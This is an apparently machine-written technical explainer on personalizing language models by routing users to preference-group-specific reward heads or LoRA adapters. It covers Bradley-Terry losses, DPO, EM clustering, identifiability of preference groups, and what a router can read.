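# Routing prompts to group-specific reward models or adapters through learned gating

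## What routing by preference group means

Routing by preference group fits a language model to people who disagree about what makes a good answer. Developers usually train on everybody's choices at once and get one model that treats everybody alike. A routed system instead has several components, called experts, each fitted to users with similar tastes. A small network, called the router or gate, selects which experts to use for each request. A preference group is a set of users whose choices between answers fit a single scoring rule, or reward function. Most published systems date from 2025 and 2026. They run on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and many rely on simulated users.

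### From choices to a reward

The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first widely used chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

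An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer someone chose. Lambert gives two answers to the question of how to sleep better. The first is a single sentence advising the reader to go to bed at the same time, avoid late caffeine and keep the room quiet and dark. The second is a plan with headings, steps for tonight, daily habits, a rule of thumb and a note on when to see a clinician. Suppose two groups of users send an assistant the same questions, including this one. The short-answer group wants the sentence and the detailed-answer group wants the plan. Neither group is mistaken, and the group asking can't be identified from the wording of the question.

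The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that in rescaled form also gives chess players their Elo ratings, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of somebody preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

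When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 points raises that chance to 88 percent, and a lead of 4 raises it to 98 percent. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

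A reward model is a language model that estimates $r$. Usually, a small linear layer called the reward head maps the network's internal state at the end of the answer to one number. Training lowers the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

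That loss does not depend on who made the choice. Suppose members of the short-answer group value the short answer 2 points above the plan, and members of the detailed-answer group value the plan 2 points above the short answer. If the groups are the same size, each answer wins half the comparisons in the pooled data, and the best single reward model rates the two as equal, which matches neither group's preference. If 70 percent of the users belong to the short-answer group, the short answer wins 65 percent of the comparisons and the model gives it a lead of about 0.63. Training against that reward pushes the assistant towards short answers for everyone, including the 30 percent who would choose the plan nearly nine times in ten. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a population mixes several such groups, a single Bradley-Terry model keeps an error that no richer reward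 function can remove.

The policy is the model that writes the answers, formally a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The last step of RLHF trains the policy to increase its reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text roughly like its training data.

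Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model because the best policy under this objective implies the reward $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. Training lowers this loss by making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting model. A team that uses DPO alone therefore has no reward model to split by group and has to separate the groups inside the policy.

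### The router

A router turns its input into one weight per expert. With $K$ experts, it computes a raw score $s_k$ for each of them from the prompt $x$ and from whatever the system knows about the user, $u$, which may be a profile, a record of past choices or nothing at all. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_k(x,u) = \frac{\exp\big(s_k(x,u)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(s_j(x,u)\big)}$$

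Where the experts are reward heads $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the routed reward of an answer is the weighted sum of their scores:

$$R(x,u,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x,u)\, r_k(x,y)$$

In the sleep example, one head might give the short answer 2 points and the plan 0, while the other does the opposite. For a user whose past choices suggest they belong to the short-answer group, the router might set weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The short answer then scores 1.8 and the plan 0.2, which gives a predicted 83 percent chance that this user prefers the short answer. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the two answers tie, as they did under the single model trained on two equal groups. A router that cannot tell the groups apart therefore does no better than the single model. Training can easily produce such a router, or one that sends nearly every request to the same head.

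The formula describes soft routing, in which every expert contributes in proportion to its weight. Top-k routing keeps only the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to one. Hard routing sends each input to exactly one expert.

The weighted sum is sensitive to the scale of each head's scores, so a head that produces large numbers can outweigh one that produces small numbers. Constant offsets between heads don't matter, because the weights do not depend on the answer and the offsets cancel when two answers are compared. For example, suppose two heads have equal weights, and the first scores the short answer 6 points higher while the second scores it 1 point lower. The weighted sum puts the short answer 2.5 points ahead, which gives it a 92 percent chance of being preferred. If the system averages the two heads' probabilities instead, the chance is only 63 percent, because no head can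 contribute a probability above 1, however large its score. Shen and colleagues mix probabilities for this stage of training. Both methods are called mixtures, but they can give different results for the same pair of answers.

### What the router can choose between

Reward heads are the smallest experts. On a shared language model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, each additional linear head adds about 4,096 weights. A head generates no text, so it affects the user only indirectly. In one arrangement, the policy generates several candidate answers, the routed reward ranks them, and the system returns the best. The choice is limited to the answers the policy generates, so if all the candidates on sleep are long plans, the short-answer head can only pick the shortest plan. In the other arrangement, the routed reward is the training signal for a policy, which must then also receive the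 information about the user. If the policy receives only the prompt, it can at best maximise the average of the routed rewards over everybody who might have typed it, so the disagreement between groups is lost again when the policy is trained.

LoRA adapters change the text a model generates. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a model's weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. For an input $h$, the layer then computes $W_0 h + BAh$ instead of $W_0 h$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) holds 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapters plus the shared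 base model take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

With one adapter per expert, the layer weights each adapter's output by the router's weight $w_k$ and computes $W_0 h + \sum_k w_k B_k A_k h$. *CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to serve users from different cultures. An operator can add a single adapter into $W_0$ in advance and lose no speed, but then every request in the batch runs through that adapter, which Hu and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. A server that answers both groups in the same batch therefore has to keep the adapters separate and accept some delay.

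The third option is a whole policy for each group. This separates the groups most cleanly, because training on one group's choices can't change the weights used for another, but it again requires storing full copies of the model. Finished answers also can't be sensibly averaged, so a router over whole policies usually picks one.

When the router selects an adapter or a whole policy, its choice directly affects the answer the user sees. If it misclassifies a member of the detailed-answer group, that user gets one sentence about caffeine and dark rooms and has no way of knowing that the system could have written the plan.

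### Where mixtures of experts come from

The architecture is much older than language models. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed a problem similar to that of the pooled reward model. When one network has to learn several different subtasks, the subtasks interfere, and the network learns slowly and generalises poorly. The paper split the work among several small networks, called experts, and added a gating network with a softmax output to weight them. Earlier designs had compared the blended output of all the experts with the correct answer, so each expert learned to correct the errors left by the others, and many experts took part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the error measure so that each expert had to produce the whole answer, while the gate moved weight towards any expert that did better than average. On a task with four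 vowels and recordings from 75 speakers, the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, but every system classified the same share of test cases correctly, 90 percent.

A companion study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), came closer to routing by person. It used ten vowels, and the gate received the speaker's identity, which the experts did not. Without being given any categories, the gate sorted the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84 percent of the men and another handled 87 percent of the children, while the women were spread over several experts. The error on the training data was 4.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for a mixture that received only the sound frequencies. For speakers outside the training set, one recording of each of three vowels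 was enough to choose an expert for each speaker. The chosen experts misclassified 6.4 percent of these speakers' other recordings.

Most of the improvement in those figures came from knowing the speaker. The single network's error also fell, from 21.8 to 6.2 percent, when it received the speaker's identity. Using separate experts added a smaller but statistically significant improvement. In modern systems too, it is not obvious how much separate experts add once a model knows something about its user.

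### Token routing and other uses of the same machinery

Readers who have recently seen the term "mixture of experts" probably saw it used in a different sense. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) placed a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a language model, with a gate that picks a few of them at each position in the text. The layer's output is again a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, but the model computes only the experts with a nonzero weight, so it can have far more parameters (up to 137 billion in the paper) with little extra computation. Many large language models now contain such layers.

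Mixture-of-experts layers use routing for efficiency. The gate takes as input the model's internal state at one token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and the experts specialise by syntax and meaning. The gate has no separate input for the user, so two people who type the same question into the same context activate the same experts, even if they prefer different kinds of answer. Sun and colleagues distinguish routing by what is being asked from routing by who is asking, and their router uses both. The two kinds of routing also differ in how evenly they should use the experts. Shazeer and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes the experts towards equal use, partly because an expert that falls behind early gets little further training. But if nine users in ten want short answers, a router over preference groups should route unevenly.

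Some systems route between reward models by reliability rather than by preference group. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes a router that chooses one reward model from a pool for each query during training. The router estimates which model is the most reliable on that query and updates the estimate as the policy changes. It does not take into account whose preferences each model represents, so a benchmark gain from this kind of routing is no evidence that a system better serves a population with divided preferences.

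### The order of the work

For the two groups in the sleep example, a developer first has to establish that the choices really do fall into groups, and that the apparent split is more than noise or a difference between the prompts people happened to send. Both groups ask the same questions, so the router can't separate them by prompt and needs a stated preference, a profile or some earlier choices. The developer then trains the experts and the router, either together or one after the other, and decides how many experts each request should use. The trained router still needs checking, because it may send everyone to one expert, choose correctly between two experts that score every answer alike, or put particular users in the wrong group. Finally, the developer tests the system against a simpler alternative. For these two groups, the obvious one is a single model with a line in its instructions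 about how long an answer the user likes.

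## Checking that preference groups exist and forming them

### What a single model loses

Take the two answers about sleep again. Suppose that members of the short-answer group choose the short answer with probability 0.9 and members of the detailed-answer group choose it with probability 0.1, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2 points in each direction. If the groups are the same size, the best single model predicts 0.5. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that knows the user's group predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and its loss is

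$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325.$$

The remaining 0.325 comes from people's own inconsistency, and the other 0.368 comes from not knowing the group. Information about the user reduces the second part. A user who picked the short answer in one earlier, equally divisive comparison belongs to the short-answer group with probability 0.9 and will pick the short answer next time with probability 0.82. Knowing that one choice lowers the expected loss to 0.471.

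Average loss can hide a small group almost completely. If only 5 percent of users want the plan, the single model predicts 0.86 and its average loss is 0.405, just 0.080 above the best possible. For that 5 percent, the loss is 1.78, far worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5. A developer who looks only at the average would see little to gain from using groups.

A single model also fails to learn the average of people's rewards. Suppose 60 percent of users value the short answer 2 points more and 40 percent value the plan 6 points more. The average reward favours the plan by 1.2 points, yet the short answer wins 53 percent of the pooled comparisons. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a 6-point preference produces hardly more wins than a 3-point one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous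 choices. According to the same paper, DPO follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

Shen and colleagues put a general lower bound on the loss of a single model. Their diversity assumption is that each of the $K$ groups supplies at least a share $\rho > 0$ of the choices on every prompt. Write $p_k$ for the probability that group $k$ prefers the first answer of a pair. For any single reward function $r$, the theorem then states

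$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[p_k]\big)\Big] + H.$$

The inner average is over pairs of answers from the policy $\pi$, the variance is across the $K$ groups, and $H$ is the loss that remains when the group is known, which is 0.325 in the example. The proof starts with the extra loss of a single model, which equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between each group's probabilities and the model's. It then averages over answer pairs inside the divergence, which cannot increase it, and applies Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities is at least twice their squared difference.

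The averaging step removes the differences between groups. In the paper's set-up, both answers are sampled independently from the same policy, and the proof never puts them in a fixed order, so each answer is as likely to come first as second. A group's probabilities of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_1$ sum to one, so its average preference probability is exactly 1/2, whatever its tastes. The variance across groups is therefore zero, and the theorem reduces to $\mathcal{L}(r) \ge H$, which holds for every model and population.

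The repair is simple. Pinsker's inequality also applies to each pair separately, so one can take the variance across groups for each pair and average afterwards:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)\big] + H.$$

For the sleep example, $K$ is 2, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16. The bound is 0.32 + 0.325 = 0.645, slightly below the true loss of 0.693. So the paper's conclusion is right, though the printed formula does not establish it. With a group of 5 percent, $\rho$ falls to 0.05 and the first term to 0.032.

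### Mean collapse, and a model that knows the user

Sun and colleagues make a related argument about the answers a model writes. They treat answers as points in the model's representation space, where the answers each culture prefers form a Gaussian cloud. They call a model with one set of weights for everybody "dense" and approximate it by a single Gaussian fitted to all the data by maximum likelihood. With two cultures, the fitted centre is $w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2$, the average of the cultures' centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ weighted by their shares of the data, $w_1$ and $w_2$. They call this mean collapse.

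If the groups are equal, each cloud has unit variance and the centres lie a distance $d$ apart, the fitted centre is $d/2$ from both. Each cloud's density there is $\exp(-d^2/8)$ times its peak. At one group's own centre that group's cloud is at its peak and the other contributes almost nothing, so

$$\frac{P(\text{midpoint})}{P(\text{group centre})} \approx 2\exp(-d^2/8).$$

At a distance of 4, the density at the midpoint is 27 percent of the density at a group's centre, and at a distance of 6 it is 2 percent. The answer the model scores highest is then one that hardly anybody wants, such as a medium-length note on sleep. The fitted Gaussian also widens to cover both clouds, and its variance along the line between the centres is $1 + d^2/4$, or 10 at a distance of 6. The approximation holds only for well-separated groups. At a distance of 2 or less, the two clouds merge into one with its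 peak in the middle, and averaging does little harm.

Unlike a single Gaussian, a language model can put half its probability on the short answer and half on the plan. If a flexible enough model were trained on both groups' favourite answers with no information about users, it would tend to write one or the other at random rather than a blend. Half the users would still get the wrong answer.

Neither argument rules out a single model that receives information about the user. Sun and colleagues write their dense model as a function of the user's profile, but their derivation then replaces it with a Gaussian whose centre is the same for every profile. If the centre can depend on the profile, a single network can reach both groups' centres with no extra variance. Likewise, one reward function $r(x,u,y)$ that takes the user as an input reaches the loss of 0.325. The remaining argument for separate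 experts is practical. Sun and colleagues claim that training suffers from gradient interference, where updates from one group's data undo updates from another's when both act on the same weights. Their derivation assumes this interference, so only experiments can settle the claim. The mathematics therefore supports collecting information about users much more than it supports building separate experts.

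### When the data can reveal groups

Most preference datasets consist of anonymous forced choices. Suppose half of the labels favour the shorter of two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this split. In the first, everybody chooses at random. In the second, half the people firmly prefer the short answer and half firmly prefer the long one. In the third, everybody considers the answers equal, or declines to compare them, and picks one only because the form offers no third option. The labels have the same distribution in all three cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help to tell the populations apart. A developer should average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a different question in the third.

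Asking some people the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different people give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tau/2,$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between people in their lasting preference, measured as the probability of choosing the first answer minus the probability of choosing the second. In the sleep example two strangers disagree half the time, while one person contradicts himself or herself with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The gap is 0.32. In a population that chooses at random both rates are 0.5 and the gap is zero. An option to abstain measures how many people have no preference to report.

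The check needs a fair amount of data for each question. If $\tau$ lies at least 0.2 from the threshold above which the developer personalises, the paper's guarantee for a single question at 95 percent confidence requires about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 single answers. The check worked with much less data in the paper's simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 repeats per question, but the simulated annotators followed the assumptions exactly. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would inflate the gap.

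A positive gap also doesn't show that people fall into groups. If users' probabilities of choosing the short answer were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the gap would be 0.107 even though there were no groups. To check for groups, the developer has to estimate the whole distribution of tastes from users' choices across many questions.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies when comparison data can reveal preference groups. It assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, with weights $\beta$ that vary between users, and that each user contributes one comparison. In its counterexample, half the users have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. For any pair of answers, the two halves' probabilities of preferring the first answer sum to one, so the pooled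 choices split evenly. Even with infinitely many users, the data would therefore be the same for every value of $\beta$, including zero, where users have no preference.

Asking each user for one choice among three answers removes the ambiguity. If the sleep example also includes a medium-length answer, which each group values 1.1 points below its favourite and 1.1 points above its least favourite, every pairwise comparison is still an even split in the pooled data. But when users pick their favourite of the three, the short answer and the plan get 38.5 percent each and the medium answer gets 23 percent, whereas indifferent users would give each answer a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an econometrics theorem showing that such choices identify the whole distribution of weights without complete rankings, given infinitely many users and enough variety in the answers.

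Three answers per user are not always necessary. The counterexample requires that each user answer only once and that the opposed groups be exactly equal in size. If the same person answers two divisive questions, the two choices agree 82 percent of the time in the sleep example, compared with 50 percent among indifferent users. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, distinguishes strict identifiability, where the data determine the groups at every parameter value, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that together have measure zero. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses the generic standard for two types of user who compare items in pairs. Equal-sized groups with exactly opposite preferences are one of these exceptions.

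In practice, groups are still hard to detect when the data fall just outside an exception. If the split changes to 60 percent short-answer users and 40 percent detailed-answer users, the short answer beats the medium one 55 percent of the time, the medium one beats the plan 55 percent of the time, and the short answer beats the plan 58 percent of the time. A single Bradley-Terry group with the first two figures would produce 60 percent for the third, so the pooled data contain slight evidence of the mixture. But a single short-answer group in which 80 percent of the labels are random would produce the same three percentages. Anonymous pairs can reveal groups only if everyone follows the assumed model closely. Recording which user made each choice and collecting several choices from each user is far safer.

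### Three ways to form groups

The simplest method is to group people by attributes they declare. Sun and colleagues condition on a profile with items such as country, religion and age, which they treat as observable stand-ins for values. The method works for users with no history, and the developer knows what each group is. It fails if the attribute is only loosely related to taste. Suppose a person's country correctly predicts whether they belong to the short-answer or detailed-answer group 70 percent of the time. The loss within each country is then 0.641. The attribute therefore recovers only 14 percent of what the single model lost, compared with 60 percent for one earlier choice by the same person.

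The repeat test can check an attribute before anyone trains an expert on it. If country fully explained the disagreement, two people from the same country would disagree no more often than one person disagrees with themselves. If country were useless, they would disagree as often as people from different countries. Chidambaram and colleagues note that fixing categories in advance is also difficult because many of the cultural, political and geographical factors behind preferences are hard to anticipate.

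**Alternating assignment and refitting.** The second method infers groups from each user's choices. It starts with $K$ reward models, assigns users to the model that best explains their choices, refits each model on its users, and repeats. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting mixtures. Chidambaram and colleagues use a soft version with policies in place of reward models. They compute the probability that user $i$ belongs to group $k$,

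$$q_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the group's share of users and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that group $k$'s model gives to the user's $j$-th choice. Each policy then trains by DPO on everybody's choices, weighted by $q_{ik}$. Hard clustering sends each user entirely to the most probable group instead.

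A few choices can be enough because the formula multiplies their probabilities. If two groups choose an answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each choice multiplies the odds between them by 9, and three consistent choices make the odds 729 to 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and eight consistent choices make them about 26 to 1. The derivation assumes that users' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they see, which holds when the developer assigns prompts at random. But users of a deployed assistant pick their own prompts, and if programmers also tend to like short answers, the procedure can treat a difference in topic as a difference in taste.

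In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an early example for language models, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward and fitted a mixture of reward models by EM, which Shen and colleagues classify as hard clustering. They trained one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group and did not route users. The experiments used GPT-2 and Tulu 2 7B.

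*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies hard clustering to simulated robots with a method called PREC. PREC first trains a shared encoder on the robots' recorded movements without preference labels, so that noisy labels can't distort it. It then freezes the encoder and alternates between assigning each user to one group and refitting a small reward decoder for each group. A decoder with only a few users overfits, which causes errors in the next round of assignments. PREC therefore also lets every user contribute, with a small weight, to the other groups' decoders. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this leaky EM and prove that each round improves a single objective. This guarantees that the objective's values converge, but not that the groups are correct.

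The clustering test used 30 scripted users in four simulated environments. Each user weighted three features of a robot's movement, such as posture and energy use, and marked 50 short clips as good or bad. The table gives the average silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users' true weights are closer to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
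|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| k-means on each user's liked and disliked clips | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| k-means on weights fitted to each user over the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC has almost no advantage over k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, run on separately fitted weights. With five groups, it scores twice as high as k-means, even though k-means had access to the true features and PREC did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to PREC pooling the labels of similar users while it forms the groups, whereas the baselines first estimate each user's tastes from 50 labels and then cluster those noisy estimates. Giving a small weight to users from other groups helped most on Walker2d, one of the robots, where it raised the average utility of the worst-off 30 percent of users from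 0.364 to 0.481. On HalfCheetah, it raised that average from 0.565 to 0.574. Each user in these tests applied a fixed formula to three features. People comparing paragraphs of text are less consistent, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

**Latent groups learned with the router.** In the third method, Shen and colleagues train the reward heads and the router together on pooled comparisons, without first assigning users to groups. The groups are whatever division of the data lowers the loss. This needs no user records, so it works with large existing datasets. But the method groups comparisons rather than people, so two choices by the same user can belong to different groups. In the first stage of training, the router's only input is the prompt, so it can only find kinds of prompts on which preferences differ.

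*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) audited joint training and found that it often fails to separate even known topics. The researchers trained five experts on Reddit questions and answers in four known categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. A conventional mixture recovered 67 percent of the categories on average and the MiCRo objective 42 percent, and both gave all experts nearly equal weight on every prompt. Adding loss terms that reward decisive routing, balanced use and differences between experts recovered all four categories. Of the 50 prompts on which each expert received the most weight, 85 percent then came from its own category, compared with 61 percent for the conventional mixture. These categories are still topics, so a cooking expert, though useful, doesn't represent the people who want short answers about cooking.

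For a system meant to serve groups of people, clustering by user is the better starting point when the developer has data on several choices by each user. New users can be grouped by declared attributes until they have made some choices. Joint training suits data without user identities, as long as the resulting experts aren't described as groups of users.

### How much data to pool

An estimate of one user's preferences is unreliable when it is based on few comparisons. Grouping that user with others adds comparisons and so reduces the noise, but it biases the estimate if the others' preferences differ.

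Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, give the trade-off a precise form for fixed datasets of pairwise choices. Each user has a vector of preference weights, and the algorithm pools the data of two users only if their vectors appear to differ by less than a threshold $\hat\gamma$. When the comparisons cover all the dimensions of taste well enough, the reward a user loses compared with the best possible policy is at most proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

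$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \hat\gamma\sqrt{f},$$

where $N$ is the number of pooled comparisons and $f$ is the fraction from users whose preferences are actually different. The first term is noise and shrinks as data accumulate. The second is bias, and it stays the same however much data the developer adds, as long as the mix of users does not change.

Pooling can backfire when users have different tastes. In an illustrative example that ignores the constants the bound leaves out, a user with 50 comparisons has a noise term of 0.14. Pooling with three like-minded users, also with 50 comparisons each, halves it to 0.07. If the pool grows to 400 comparisons, half of them from users with different tastes, at a threshold of 0.2, noise falls to 0.05 but bias adds 0.14. The total of 0.19 is worse than the 0.14 from using the first user's data alone.

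The algorithm guards against this by starting with every user alone. It computes a confidence interval for each estimated vector and links two users only if their vectors are closer than the threshold even after allowing for both intervals. A user with little data has a wide interval, so the algorithm links them to nobody. This is safe, but the users who would benefit most from shared data get none. The bias disappears if the threshold is no larger than the smallest true difference between groups, but the developer rarely knows that difference. In experiments on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, the method lost 61 percent less reward than k-means.

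*Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers the simpler case in which users give numerical rewards. When every user has plenty of data, it recommends an algorithm that needs no threshold. That algorithm wrongly merges users when data are scarce, so the paper recommends the cautious one with a threshold in that case.

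PREC's results agree with the theory when each user has few labels. With 50 or 100 labels per user, policies for three or five groups served the simulated population better on average than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

### How many groups

Methods with a fixed number of groups, $K$, leave the developer to choose that number. Shen and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. Wang and colleagues choose it according to the complexity of each dataset. Kim and colleagues regard it partly as a regulatory question, because a maker of powered exoskeletons has to validate every policy it ships. The threshold method of Liu and colleagues needs no $K$, but the developer has to choose the threshold instead. The method also gives each user their own set of neighbours, and these sets can overlap, so a developer who wants a few experts still has to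 decide how many.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, having too few reward heads was worse than having too many. On a dataset with nine criteria for judging answers, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy, models with one or five heads underfitted. With more than five, the accuracy of the best head for each criterion stayed about level, and surplus heads tended to receive low weights. But adding heads made the router harder to train and increased the number of labelled examples it needed. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated.

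Their results for ten heads show that the number of heads can far exceed the number of distinct tastes. Three heads scored above 90 percent on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy. Six others scored below 40 percent on all three and at least 70 percent on creativity and storytelling. The remaining head differed from both sets. Extra heads were also found to be fairly harmless, but those heads shared all the data. When each user belongs to only one group, each extra group leaves less data for the others. PREC's 30 users supplied 1,500 labels, an average of 750 per group with two groups and 300 with five.

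A developer can test $K$ and the existence of groups together by holding back some choices from every user. The developer fits the models with one group, then two, then three, each time inferring each user's group from the remaining choices and measuring the loss on those held back. In the sleep example, the loss would drop from 0.693 to nearly 0.325 at two groups and then stop improving. If tastes varied smoothly, the loss would keep falling a little with each added group, and the choice of $K$ would depend on available resources. Repeating the fit from different starting points shows whether the same users end up together. This check should compare only which users share a group, because the group numbers are arbitrary and can change from run to run.

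## Choosing what the router reads

A router can separate two users only if its input differs between them. Developers can choose from four kinds of input, which differ in what they require from users and what they reveal about them.

| Input | What it can reveal | What it costs the user | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The topic, and sometimes who tends to ask about it | Nothing | Never |
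| A stated wish or context | What the user wants, in the user's own words | Working out the wish and writing it down | When the user has no settled wish or doesn't bother |
| A demographic profile | Tastes common among similar people | Personal data | When the user declines to give it |
| Past choices | How this user really chooses | Reading and comparing answers | On the first visit |

### The prompt alone

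Suppose a router receives only the prompt. For any pair of answers, its best possible prediction is the rate at which the people who send that prompt prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\, p_k(x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $P(k \mid x)$ is group $k$'s share of the people who send prompt $x$, and $p_k$ is the chance that a member of that group prefers the first answer. If both groups ask the same questions equally often, each group's share is the same for every prompt, and the best the router can do is weight the experts by the groups' population shares. In the sleep example, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss therefore stays at the single model's 0.693, even if the two reward heads have learned the groups' tastes perfectly.

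The prompt becomes useful when the groups ask different things. If nine in ten of the people who ask how to sleep before an exam belong to the short-answer group, the router can predict 0.82 on that prompt. The loss there falls to 0.471, the same as if the router had seen one earlier choice by the user, but one person in ten still gets the wrong expert.

The topic of a prompt can also determine what almost everyone prefers. For example, hardly anyone who asks for the capital of Peru wants a plan with headings. A single reward model also receives the prompt, so it can learn such preferences without a router. A gain from prompt-only routing may therefore mean only that the experts have specialised by topic.

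*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces a tutoring benchmark that comes close to the unfavourable case. Simulated students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a compact cheat-sheet, and a language model playing the student chooses between the two answers. Each question ends with a remark about the asker's needs, such as wanting a line to quote in an exam, but the benchmark draws these remarks at random, regardless of the student. A method's score is the percentage of avoidable loss it removes. Showing two random styles scores 0, and scoring 100 would require showing the best two styles on every question.

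One method learned from earlier students which styles suit which questions but ignored the current student's choices. It scored 17, 31 and 33 on three test populations. Another method ignored the question as well and scored 17, 32 and 34, so using the question alone did not help. Showing each student the fixed pair of styles that, in hindsight, suited them best would have scored 76, 66 and 68. A reference that also adapted each student's pair to the question reached 85, 81 and 82, so the question did help once the system knew who was asking.

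### A stated wish

In the sleep example, if a request such as "keep it short" identifies the user's group correctly 95 percent of the time, the loss falls to 0.405. This recovers 78 percent of what the single model lost, compared with 60 percent when the router reads one earlier choice. Shen and colleagues add stated instructions or user metadata in a second stage of training because the prompt often leaves the user's intent unclear.

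If one user in ten states a wish, a router that relies on stated wishes still misses nine-tenths of the possible gain. A wish may also apply to fewer questions than its wording suggests, so a router that receives one still needs the prompt. In one of the populations simulated by Puech and colleagues, a student can want a compact definition to quote for one kind of question, a fully worked numerical example for another, and leading questions when the topic is why something is true. "Keep it short" would serve that student badly on two of the three kinds. In the study's development data, differences between student profiles in their average liking for each style made up 32 percent of the variation in scores. Shifts from question to question within a session made up 48 percent, although part of that came from the simulated student's inconsistency.

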